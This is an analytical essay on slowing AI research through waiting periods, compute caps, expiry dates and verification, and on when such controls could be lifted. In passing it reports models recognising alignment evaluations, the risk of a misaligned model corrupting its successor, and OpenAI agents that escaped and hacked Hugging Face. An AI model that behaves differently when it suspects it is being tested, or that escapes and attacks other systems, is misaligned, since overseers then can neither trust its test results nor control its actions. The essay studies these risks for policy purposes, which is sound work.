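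A government that imposes a single pause therefore has little idea whether it will cover the most dangerous period. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* makes this objection and adds that pausing too early stops people from learning when the critical period will come. If a wait applies to every new model instead, no one has to predict the right year.

### Why a delay can be longer than the wait

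Gould and Bostock explain that during the wait, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. A 60-day wait therefore delays progress by less than 60 days. But the company loses some time with every new model, and these delays add up.

Suppose a company needs 180 days of research to build its next model, and each new model lets it do research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. Without a waiting period, it builds the second model in 120 days (180/1.5). With a 60-day wait, it works at the old speed for the first 60 days, then does the remaining 120 days' worth of research at the new speed, which takes 80 days. The total is 140 days, so the wait delays the second model by 20 days.

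| Model | Day ready without a wait | Day ready with a 60-day wait | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 180 | 0 |
| 2 | 300 | 320 | 20 |
| 3 | 380 | 420 | 40 |
| 4 | 433 | 493 | 60 |
| 5 | 469 | 547 | 78 |
| 6 | 493 | 584 | 92 |
| 7 | 508 | 616 | 107 |
| 8 | 519 | 639 | 120 |

By the fifth model, the company builds each new model in less time than the waiting period lasts, so it has to do all the work with a model two generations old. The eighth model takes 24 days to build, instead of the 11 it would take without the wait. A 14-day wait in the same example would delay the eighth model by about 33 days. The numbers in this example are invented, so the results are close to Gould and Bostock's only by chance.

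Häggström's simpler calculation gives a higher figure of 84 days (6 × 14). He supposes that six more generations of models remain before Anthropic loses control, and that all progress stops during each 14-day wait. He intended this as a generous estimate of what the policy could achieve. Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. None of these calculations gives a delay close to that, with either a 14-day or a 60-day wait.

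A waiting period also delays a company more when AI contributes more to AI research. If new models hardly sped up research, being unable to use them would hardly slow it. The waiting period could therefore stay in place after a slowdown with little downside, like the speed limit that Forethought suggested.

### Caps on computing power

A cap on the computing power used for capabilities research slows that research even if AI contributes little to it. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. A cap would make the company move most of that 64% to serving customers, safety research or monitoring, and an auditor would check its records.

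METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, and attributed 80% of the acceleration over the past year to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks the share is below 50%, because when researchers become more productive, their company also has a reason to buy them more computing power. If so, limits on computing power could affect more of the acceleration than METR's figure implies.

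Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. In Larsen and Dean's example, a cut from 64% to 15% leaves researchers with 23% of their previous computing power. If labour stayed the same, progress would slow to about 52% of its previous speed (0.23^0.45). The real fall would be larger, because AIs doing research also use computing power that counts towards the cap.

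But the cap limits researchers to a share of the company's computing power, and that total keeps growing. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, researchers will have as much as before the cap after about 19 months. The cap leaves research computing power permanently about 19 months behind but doesn't slow its growth. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), the length of tasks that AI can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of computing power, so halving one rate halves the other. On that model, a lasting slowdown requires a cap that tightens as the company buys chips, or a limit on the chips themselves. But the model rules out an explosion driven by software alone, a possibility that worries many supporters of a cap.

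Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine a compute cap with a waiting period, because a cap slows research at once while the benefits of a waiting period come later. They also describe a freeze, which bars companies from using models above a fixed level of capability for AI research, however old the models are. A freeze doesn't expire, so a government that chose one would have to decide explicitly whether and when to end it.

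Larsen and Dean think the year of delay that a cap might provide would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to put a more durable policy in place, so governments would have to agree on the next control before the delay ends.

### What people learn by waiting

A company can learn something about a new model during a waiting period, but how much depends on what it does with the model. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, wants the public to have used a model for at least 90 days before the model helps build its successor. He argues that if a company doesn't trust its monitoring enough to release a model, it certainly shouldn't trust that monitoring to catch the same model corrupting its successor. Yedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, supports the idea but doubts that a trouble-free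 release is strong evidence that a model is safe for AI research.

Doubt about a model can be reasonable even after a waiting period ends. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a new model is misaligned, and a 30% chance that a misaligned model would cause visible trouble within 90 days. After 90 quiet days, the chance that the model is misaligned is still about 15%. If the chance of visible trouble were 90% instead of 30%, the chance of misalignment would fall to about 2%. A longer release would not necessarily help, because members of the public mostly don't ask a model to design training runs and might never see the behaviour that matters most.

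Anthropic's pretraining delay produced a more concrete result. Amodei reported that it had helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. But that figure doesn't measure how many serious flaws remain. A large number could mean that the systems are now much safer, or that they were in worse condition than anyone had thought.

Waiting can also add risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each new level of capability arrives, but it also exposes people to the risks of each level for longer. If current models carried a 1% chance of a disaster each month, waiting three more months would add about three percentage points to the total risk, unless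 protection improved.

In one of Gan's baseline cases, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts this to 51% without delaying any capability. The best rule he tested that also slowed capability research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point. This suggests that a short slowdown may matter less than how much safety research a company does. It doesn't show that a long slowdown would be useless, because the regulator in his model allows only limited delays.

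### Terrorism alerts with and without dates

The United States has tried terrorism warnings both with and without end dates. In March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September, the government introduced a five-colour scale for the risk of attack: green (low), blue (general), yellow (significant), orange (high) and red (severe). Officials moved the national level between yellow and orange several times but never lowered it to blue or green. In August 2006, after British police broke up a plot to bomb airliners over the Atlantic, they raised the level for all commercial flights. Aviation then stayed at orange until the government abolished the scale in 2011.

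Terrorists plan in secret, so a year without an attack could mean that the threat had faded or that security was working. Officials also had little to gain from lowering the threat level, since few people would thank them if nothing happened, and everyone would know who had lowered it if an attack followed. Officials who lifted controls on AI research would be in much the same position.

Since April 2011, every US terrorism alert has had an expiry date, which the Secretary of Homeland Security can extend if new information justifies it. This suits a specific plot, because police may arrest the plotters or the information may go out of date. The government issued no alerts in the first four and a half years. In December 2015, it added bulletins about general threats rather than specific plots. These also had expiry dates, but for the next four years officials usually issued a new one around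 the time the old one ran out.

An AI acceleration warning would resemble the bulletins more than the alerts, since it concerns a continuing trend. An expiry date would probably lead to repeated renewals, as it has in WHO's polio emergency. Renewals still have some value, because officials have to restate their reasons every few months and others can check whether those reasons have changed. Under the colour scale, officials could leave the level at yellow for years without explaining why.

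### Lapse or renewal

A law with an expiry date also needs a rule for what happens if officials can't agree by then. The rule determines whether supporters of the control have to win a new decision to keep it or opponents have to win one to remove it. It could decide the outcome, because informed people already disagree about whether AI research is accelerating at all.

Katja Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, thinks people worry too much about permanent controls on AI. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), she argues that if AI development stopped, it would be unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She also considers the harm from too much regulation minuscule compared with the harm from too little.

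In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, the pseudonymous author wolajacy (2026) expects a pause to cause an AI winter, a long period of low investment. Wolajacy argues that money drives AI progress in the short run and that investors follow momentum, so once they left, only the slow improvement of chips would drive progress. Wolajacy also considers never developing superintelligence worse than even a moderate risk of extinction.

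Grace and wolajacy could both be partly right. AI funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and both times it took years to return. This supports Grace's view that development would restart and wolajacy's view that restarting could be hard. Neither argument has much force against a 60-day wait, during which companies would keep their staff and customers.

Leicht (2026) warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that a country could halt AI progress and then resume it in a worse position. He prefers pacing, which he compares to "flattening the curve" in an epidemic. The comparison is imperfect because AI capability, unlike infections, doesn't come back down.

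How much a country would lose by stopping depends on what its rivals do. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the American advantage over China is mainly a ninefold lead in computing power, which a few months of slower research would not remove. The lead could shrink if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips and American companies did not. Lifland would accept some risk in order to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to it. His pause could therefore end because diplomacy had failed, with AI no safer than before.

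An example with invented numbers shows how these disagreements affect the choice. Suppose a control is about to expire, and officials think there is a 20% chance that protection is still inadequate. Lifting the control would cause 100 units of harm if protection is inadequate and none if it is adequate. Each six-month extension causes 5 units of harm by delaying benefits.

| What happens | Chance that protection is inadequate when the control ends | Cost of delay | Expected harm | Total |
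|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control lapses now | 20% | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Six-month extension, protection improves | 10% | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Six-month extension, little changes | 18% | 5 | 18 | 23 |
| Six-month extension, protection improves but a rival gains ground | 10% | 13 | 10 | 23 |
| Control stays for four years | 2% | 40 | 2 | 42 |

An extension is worthwhile in the second row but not in the third, where protection hardly improves. The fourth row adds 8 units for Leicht's concern about resuming in a worse position. In the last row, the control almost eliminates the danger but lasts so long that letting it lapse would have been better.

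Grace would object that 100 units is far too low. If inadequate protection did 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm from letting the control lapse would be 200 units, compared with only 60 from keeping it for four years. Wolajacy would object that 40 units is far too low for a halt that scared investors away for a decade. They disagree mostly about the size of these two numbers, and choosing an expiry date can't settle that.

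The law could also loosen limits gradually instead of either keeping them or ending them entirely. If officials had not agreed by the deadline, a cap on research computing power could rise from 15% to 25%, then rise again six months later unless they voted to stop it. Like lifting a pause in stages, this would reduce any sudden jump in capability. Officials could also observe the effects of each step before the next, although some harms might not appear in time.

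With the original numbers, a six-month extension is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of inadequate protection by more than five percentage points. Officials could use a similar test at every deadline, but they would need evidence of how much protection had improved since the last one.

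## Lifting controls when safeguards have matured

Officials could keep a control on AI research in place until safeguards were good enough. Capability (C) would stay where it is while protection (P) caught up, and officials would lift the control when the margin of safety, P − C, rose to zero.

There are precedents for lifting controls once safeguards have matured. The WHO ended the COVID-19 emergency on similar grounds while the virus was still spreading. American scientists resumed their recombinant DNA experiments under rules that matched laboratory containment to the risk.

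However, the criterion suits only models that a company still controls, including those it uses for its own research. Users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3, so protection against it has to come from elsewhere, such as from companies patching their software.

### Four minimum safeguards

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes four safeguards that officials could require. A group of 20 people from universities, companies, civil society and government broadly agreed on them at a two-day workshop. The tests in the last column of the table are illustrations and don't come from the paper.

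| Safeguard | When developers need it | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Staff thoroughly understand how the company trains its AI systems, tests them and makes them safe | Before AI agents automate most research and engineering | Plant errors in a training run and see whether staff find them |
| Tools detect AI agents that badly misuse computing power | Before AI agents automate most research and engineering | Start an unauthorised training run and see whether anyone notices |
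| The company quickly tells its government about potentially catastrophic risks | Before AI agents can rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities | Compare what the company knew with what it reported, and when |
| Security stops people and AI systems from stealing critical software | Before AI agents can rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities | Hire skilled attackers to try |

Clymer and colleagues define both stages. AI agents automate most of a company's research when losing them would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. They can rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities if, within about a year, they could improve AI systems to the point where those systems could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. They would have to do this with less than 100 times the computing power of a leading training run and help from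 no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills.

The tests can reveal a weak safeguard more easily than they can prove a strong one. A state with more time and money might steal a model that hired attackers could not. Understanding is probably the hardest of the four to preserve, because AI systems increasingly do the work that staff are supposed to understand. Clymer and colleagues warn developers not to rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them.

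A company could meet all four conditions and still have a model with dangerous aims, which is why the paper calls them a bare minimum. Even meeting that minimum takes time. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation, so a company that started preparing only when a halt began would not be ready a year later.

### What the companies require of themselves

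The leading developers have their own frameworks, which describe when automating AI research becomes dangerous and what they will do about it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats its threshold as crossed if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation.

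Dramatic acceleration means that a company makes two years' worth of normal progress in one. Suppose a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double that rate, the yearly gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic must observe or expect such a doubling, find it plausible that automation caused much of it, and think the trend will probably lead to even greater acceleration.

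On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic didn't think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold on its own.

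Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97, just under two, from figures in Anthropic's private risk report for the summer. In the ninefold example, that would be a 76-fold gain in a year instead of 81-fold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's own estimate of the acceleration has a wide interval, from roughly 1.3-fold to threefold.

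Anthropic didn't have to stop work when it met the threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the company had originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise in February 2026. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

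Anthropic's present policy separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, to run ambitious security projects, and to assess its models' alignment systematically. If it heavily redacts a risk report on models past the threshold, at least one outside expert must review the full version.

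Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are closer to an exit criterion. A developer should argue convincingly that its models would not make any user or thief, even one backed by a leading state, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. It should argue the same for its own employees, including the chief executive, and show that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet these standards unilaterally.

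Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument for safety or no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor that will soon have a comparable model can already make a strong argument for safety, Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. The first delay could therefore end because a rival had caught up, even if Anthropic's safeguards had not improved. Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and some of them are careless. The policy also describes how Anthropic can cross the threshold, but not how the company could later determine that it had dropped back below.

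Anthropic is free to do more than it has promised. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. But a pause in releases doesn't by itself stop a company from using its models for research, which is what acceleration warnings are about.

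The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI must then have strong security controls. The "Critical" level means either a superhuman AI research scientist or several months in which each new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. At that point OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Safeguards could therefore end the halt, but in 2025 OpenAI had not yet written the standard they would have to meet.

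In August 2026, after its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It responded by securing its research environments and expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used and that the company is rewriting the framework.

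In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further by proposing to apply the condition during training, before deployment. The company now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

Google DeepMind worries about the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models", a phrase Clymer and colleagues quote from its 2025 framework. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* also sets two capability levels. The first is AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates, and the second is AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at similar cost. If a model reaches either level, the company must review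 a safety case for it before releasing it or using it internally on a large scale.

| Framework | Threshold | What must be in place before work goes on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI could replace all research staff, or has doubled the pace of progress | No fixed safeguards while rivals are close; a strong safety argument if Anthropic is clearly ahead |
| OpenAI, April 2025, High | AI helps each researcher as much as a capable engineer would | Strong security controls |
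| OpenAI, April 2025, Critical | Superhuman AI researcher, or model generations in a fifth of the time | Safeguards and security to a Critical standard, with development halted until OpenAI specifies them |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI substantially accelerates progress, or automates any AI research team | A reviewed safety case before release or large-scale internal use |

In all three frameworks, the company that wants to continue also decides whether it may. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that it adds little to the risk posed by other developers.

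### Blocking models and agreeing on limits

Amodei wants legislation that would block models that pass capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. Companies could then no longer use a competitor's progress as an excuse for not meeting the standard, at least within one country. But "matching" is hard to define. If models can complete tasks four times as long as before, and a safeguard goes from stopping 90% of attacks to stopping 97%, nobody can tell from those figures whether safety has kept up.

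Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want developers to agree on limits. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes the two principles from their proposal of the same name. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and would let developers pass each capability threshold only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, adds that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

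Downes considers this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is too harsh if developers really have to produce evidence before each limit rises, because the limit then holds until they do. But he would be right if nobody specified what evidence was sufficient. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also treats continued progress as imperative, so the company plainly expects the limits to rise.

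A limit also needs a measure. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. Better predictions mean lower perplexity, so an agreement might forbid models below a certain figure.

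Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected relying on it to push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

Suppose the agreed limit is a perplexity of 5 and a company has a model at 5.1. The company could stop improving the model's prediction of text and use reinforcement learning to make it much better at programming and research. Perplexity might not fall, so the company would comply while its model became more dangerous. It would also be doing more of the training for which OpenAI itself wants safety documents. Perplexity could still be useful alongside tests of what models can do, but officials could not safely decide whether to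 lift or keep a control based on perplexity alone.

### A moving target

Even with perfect measurements, a criterion for lifting controls could fail if it covered only the models that exist when officials apply it. Suppose capability stands at 16 and safeguards are adequate only up to 4, but that limit doubles every six months. A government halts capability research. The limit reaches 8 after six months and 16 after a year, which matches capability, so officials lift the halt.

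Capability then starts to double every four months, while safeguards continue as before.

| Months after the halt ends | Capability | Level that safeguards cover | Capability as a multiple of that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 32 | 25 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 64 | 40 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 128 | 64 | 2.0 |
| 24 | 1,024 | 256 | 4.0 |

Officials were right that protection was adequate on the day they lifted the halt, but a year later capability is twice what safeguards cover. Another halt would close the gap in six months, but the gap would reopen as soon as research resumed.

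If this cycle kept repeating, capability would double three times every 18 months, or once every six months on average, the same rate as safeguards. A government that insists on adequate safeguards will therefore hold capability to the pace of safeguards in the long run, whether it uses repeated halts or a steady speed limit. The advantage of a steady limit is that it doesn't expose people to the gap between capability and safeguards that grows between halts.

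Officials could instead wait until safeguards were ahead of capability. If the original halt lasted 18 months, safeguards would cover a capability level of 32 when it ended, and capability would take a year to catch up, at a level of 128. The extra six months of halt would provide twelve months of adequate protection. The criterion for lifting controls has to cover the next models as well as the present one, either by requiring such a lead or by limiting how fast capability may grow afterwards.

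Anthropic has moved in this direction. In October it said that rules against deploying dangerous models may also need to address the speed of research, and it plans a framework for this by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

The example assumes that safeguards keep improving during a halt, but they might not. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could have learned little from them about today's risks. He considers current models an almost endless source of insight. But by the same reasoning, research on a model at level 16 may not show how to make one at level 32 safe, and during a long halt researchers could eventually learn most of what they can from the existing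 models.

Safeguards might also improve faster than in the example if AI systems did much of the safety research. If safeguards doubled every four months too, the gap would never open.

### How mature safeguards are

A few safeguards have met a standard set in advance. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. It built an automated system to do this and compared the results with those from bounties that ran from April to September. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached the goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

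This is a good model for an exit criterion, because Anthropic published the standard, the comparison and a deadline before it knew the result. But Anthropic evaluated its own work, and a better method for finding weaknesses does not show that the company has fixed them. Bounty hunters are also less capable attackers than states.

For misalignment, the evidence is less direct. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument on eight claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that the company hasn't noticed. Another is that Anthropic would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have such misalignment. The argument therefore depends heavily on the misalignment being absent, which Anthropic infers partly from experience with earlier models and partly from tests of the current ones.

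Those tests lose value when models recognise them, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its report. The UK AI Security Institute later reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that misbehaved only when it suspected nothing would misbehave in at most 4% of such tests. Testers might still catch it if they ran enough tests, but they would have to treat a 4% failure rate as a serious warning rather than a rare glitch.

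Interpretability research could help because it studies a model's internal workings, which may be harder to fake than its behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team has found it difficult to explain models completely, but that translating their internal activity into text works better. Anthropic already uses tools that do this in its monitoring, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard. The team now concentrates on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. In the example above, capability would grow about 23-fold in that time if nobody slowed it.

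AI systems can already do some safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues describe how AI agents reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

The TASTE results are less encouraging. Models did worse than people at choosing between pairs of safety proposals, and when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, newer models scored near or below the 50% expected from guessing. AI agents therefore seem better at fixing an already defined failure than at judging which problems matter. Capability research has far more clear scores to improve than safety research does, so automation may speed up capabilities more than safeguards.

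Amodei believes that with the right choices developers can make the risks very small, and he writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems in practice, but calls even the best standard Anthropic has in mind "woefully inadequate" for what is coming. If he is right, safeguards as developers now understand them might never catch up, in which case controls would never be lifted under this criterion.

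### Westover's objections to safety cases

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) rejects, at least for now, the use of safety cases by officials to decide whether development may continue. Under this approach, a company would have to persuade outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape human control, and halt development if the auditors were not convinced.

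Westover thinks it would be a mistake to block only the deployments that would cause direct harm, even if auditors had a magic box that could always identify them. Thieves could steal a model or its recipe before anyone deployed it, and security researchers broke into Anthropic in October. Waiting until a model is nearly dangerous is also like driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected.

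He also expects the rule to discourage companies from releasing their models or running tests in which the models might behave badly, because evidence of danger could halt development. The public would then know less about what the models can do. A company's promise to stop later is also hard to believe, whereas slowing down now shows that the company is serious and makes it easier for others to join.

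His main objection is that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgement, under heavy pressure to let work continue, and would probably approve dangerous models. Companies would carry on as before, but with official approval. Loose standards would also leave room for favouritism between companies.

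The companies' statements support him on this point. OpenAI treats safety cases as an aspiration and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out that a model had reached its earlier threshold for automated research was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

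Westover would restrict AI research immediately. For example, companies might have to wait six months before using a new model for AI research, or cut the computing power they use for that research to a tenth of its level at the end of 2026. He would use the time to improve security and alignment, develop a science of risk assessment and seek an international ban.

The best reply is that his objections are mostly about when to stop, and safety cases may be more useful for deciding when to start again. Uncertainty favours companies if they are free to continue until auditors find a problem, but it keeps a halt in place if one is already in force and a company has to justify ending it.

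Westover's own plan would eventually need something like a safety case. He wants the international ban to last until there is a science of how to build powerful AI safely. Somebody would then have to judge whether that science was good enough and whether a particular model complied with it, and the obvious way to do that is a structured argument backed by evidence. His complaint that safety cases ignore theft applies only to narrow ones. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry already cover stolen models and malicious insiders, and OpenAI's guidelines cover training.

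This reply doesn't remove the pressure on auditors. Companies would lose money every month that a halt continued, and a vague standard would give them plenty to argue about. Westover himself worries both that safety cases might stop development for too long and that they might not stop it at all. Either could happen if nobody knows what counts as a good case.

Officials could reduce the problem by setting the tests before the halt and lifting it in parts. Anthropic expects the earliest arguments about misaligned models to rest mainly on what the models can't do. A company could use such an argument to resume work with weaker models, while the strongest stayed off limits for AI research. The argument wouldn't work for the models that had caused the warning, because their capability was the reason for the halt. A government that honestly applied a safeguard-based criterion in late 2026 would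 have to keep the halt in place for those models, and couldn't tell companies how long it would last.

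## Lifting controls when compliance can be verified

A halt that waits for mature safeguards could last for years, but it doesn't have to forbid the same things throughout. A government may have to stop all AI work because inspectors can't tell permitted work from forbidden work. If they learn to tell the difference, a narrower rule can replace the halt.

The company in Larsen and Dean's example uses most of its computing power for capabilities research, but it also serves customers and checks for misuse. A government that wanted to stop only the capabilities research, but couldn't distinguish it from the rest, would have to switch off everything. If the government could reliably verify how the computing power was used, it could forbid that research and let the company keep serving customers.

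Verification makes it less burdensome for a government to hold AI capability at its current level. It doesn't make AI less dangerous, because it changes neither protection (P) nor capability (C), and the margin of safety is P − C. Meeting a verification criterion therefore usually changes the form of a control without ending it.

IFP warns that without better verification technology, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. Within one country, the threat of legal action may already be enough to enforce a targeted rule. Rival states can't rely on each other's courts, so a reliable international agreement would probably require large-scale inspections or data-centre shutdowns. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) notes that the political feasibility of such agreements can depend on whether states can check one another's compliance.

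*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written with this problem in mind. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development. Under the draft, a data centre's operator must switch off its AI chips if inspectors can't be confident about what the chips are doing. Factories must also stop making AI chips until inspectors can track the output. Better checks would end both shutdowns, but the ban on dangerous training would continue.

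### What inspectors can measure

Ideally, inspectors would verify that a model was safe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers restrictions based on approved safety cases, but finds them hard to discuss while AI safety is so poorly understood. It uses limits on computing power as a substitute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that such limits are attractive because people can measure computing power and only a few companies have large amounts of it.

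MIRI's draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and does not restrict smaller runs. Further training of existing models has a lower ceiling of 10^23.

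No single method can verify such rules, because each leaves something out.

| Method | What it observes | What it can miss | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited disclosures | How a company divides its computing power | Mislabelled work and undeclared chips | A proposal that companies would have to build and test |
| Embedded evaluators | What staff and their AI systems are working on | Work at other sites | Could start now, given enough trained staff |
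| Chip and data-centre tracking | Where chips are | What the chips are doing, and small clusters | Feasible for large sites, doubtful for small ones |
| Meters and spot checks | What kind of work declared chips do | Undeclared chips and small hidden jobs | Mostly without working prototypes |
| Checks built into chips | What chips do, possibly from a distance | Chips without the checks, and hidden flaws | Probably years away in a secure form |

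### Audited computing disclosures

Larsen and Dean want companies to log every computing job, recording who ran it, which chips it used, how long it ran, and whether its results feed into training. Each company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. AI systems and human reviewers would then classify the jobs, and the company would publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. Work that improves capabilities would count as capabilities research even if it also improved safety.

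A company could cheat by mislabelling jobs or leaving them out. In Larsen and Dean's example, 7% of the computing power is idle because chips are broken, newly installed or held in reserve. If a company subject to the 15% cap on capabilities research secretly used these idle chips too, it would have 22% of its computing power for that research. That is nearly 50% more than the cap allows, and an auditor who saw only the company's logs would not notice.

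Honest companies would also face difficult cases. Larsen and Dean concede that they can't define capabilities research precisely, and that they published the scheme quickly, without much confidence in its details. But they argue that almost any form of pacing needs a similar scheme. Otherwise a company could follow a safety rule on the chips its auditors knew about and ignore it on the rest.

### Evaluators inside companies

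An evaluator inside a company can ask what a computing job is for, which a log may not show. MIRI's draft would place American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies. Officials would also interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff in total, perhaps a few hundred of them critical.

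The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two permanent inspectors in each commercial nuclear power plant. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to similarly place staff in frontier AI companies, where they could learn about major research projects and the use of unreleased models. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the centre.

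Evaluators could also learn about events that companies don't have to report. California's frontier AI law relies on companies to disclose how they manage risks and on government bodies to check those disclosures. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), calls the law a critical first step but says California must strengthen its system of assessment and get enough information about serious incidents. According to IFP, neither this law nor a similar one in New York would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had escaped and hacked other companies.

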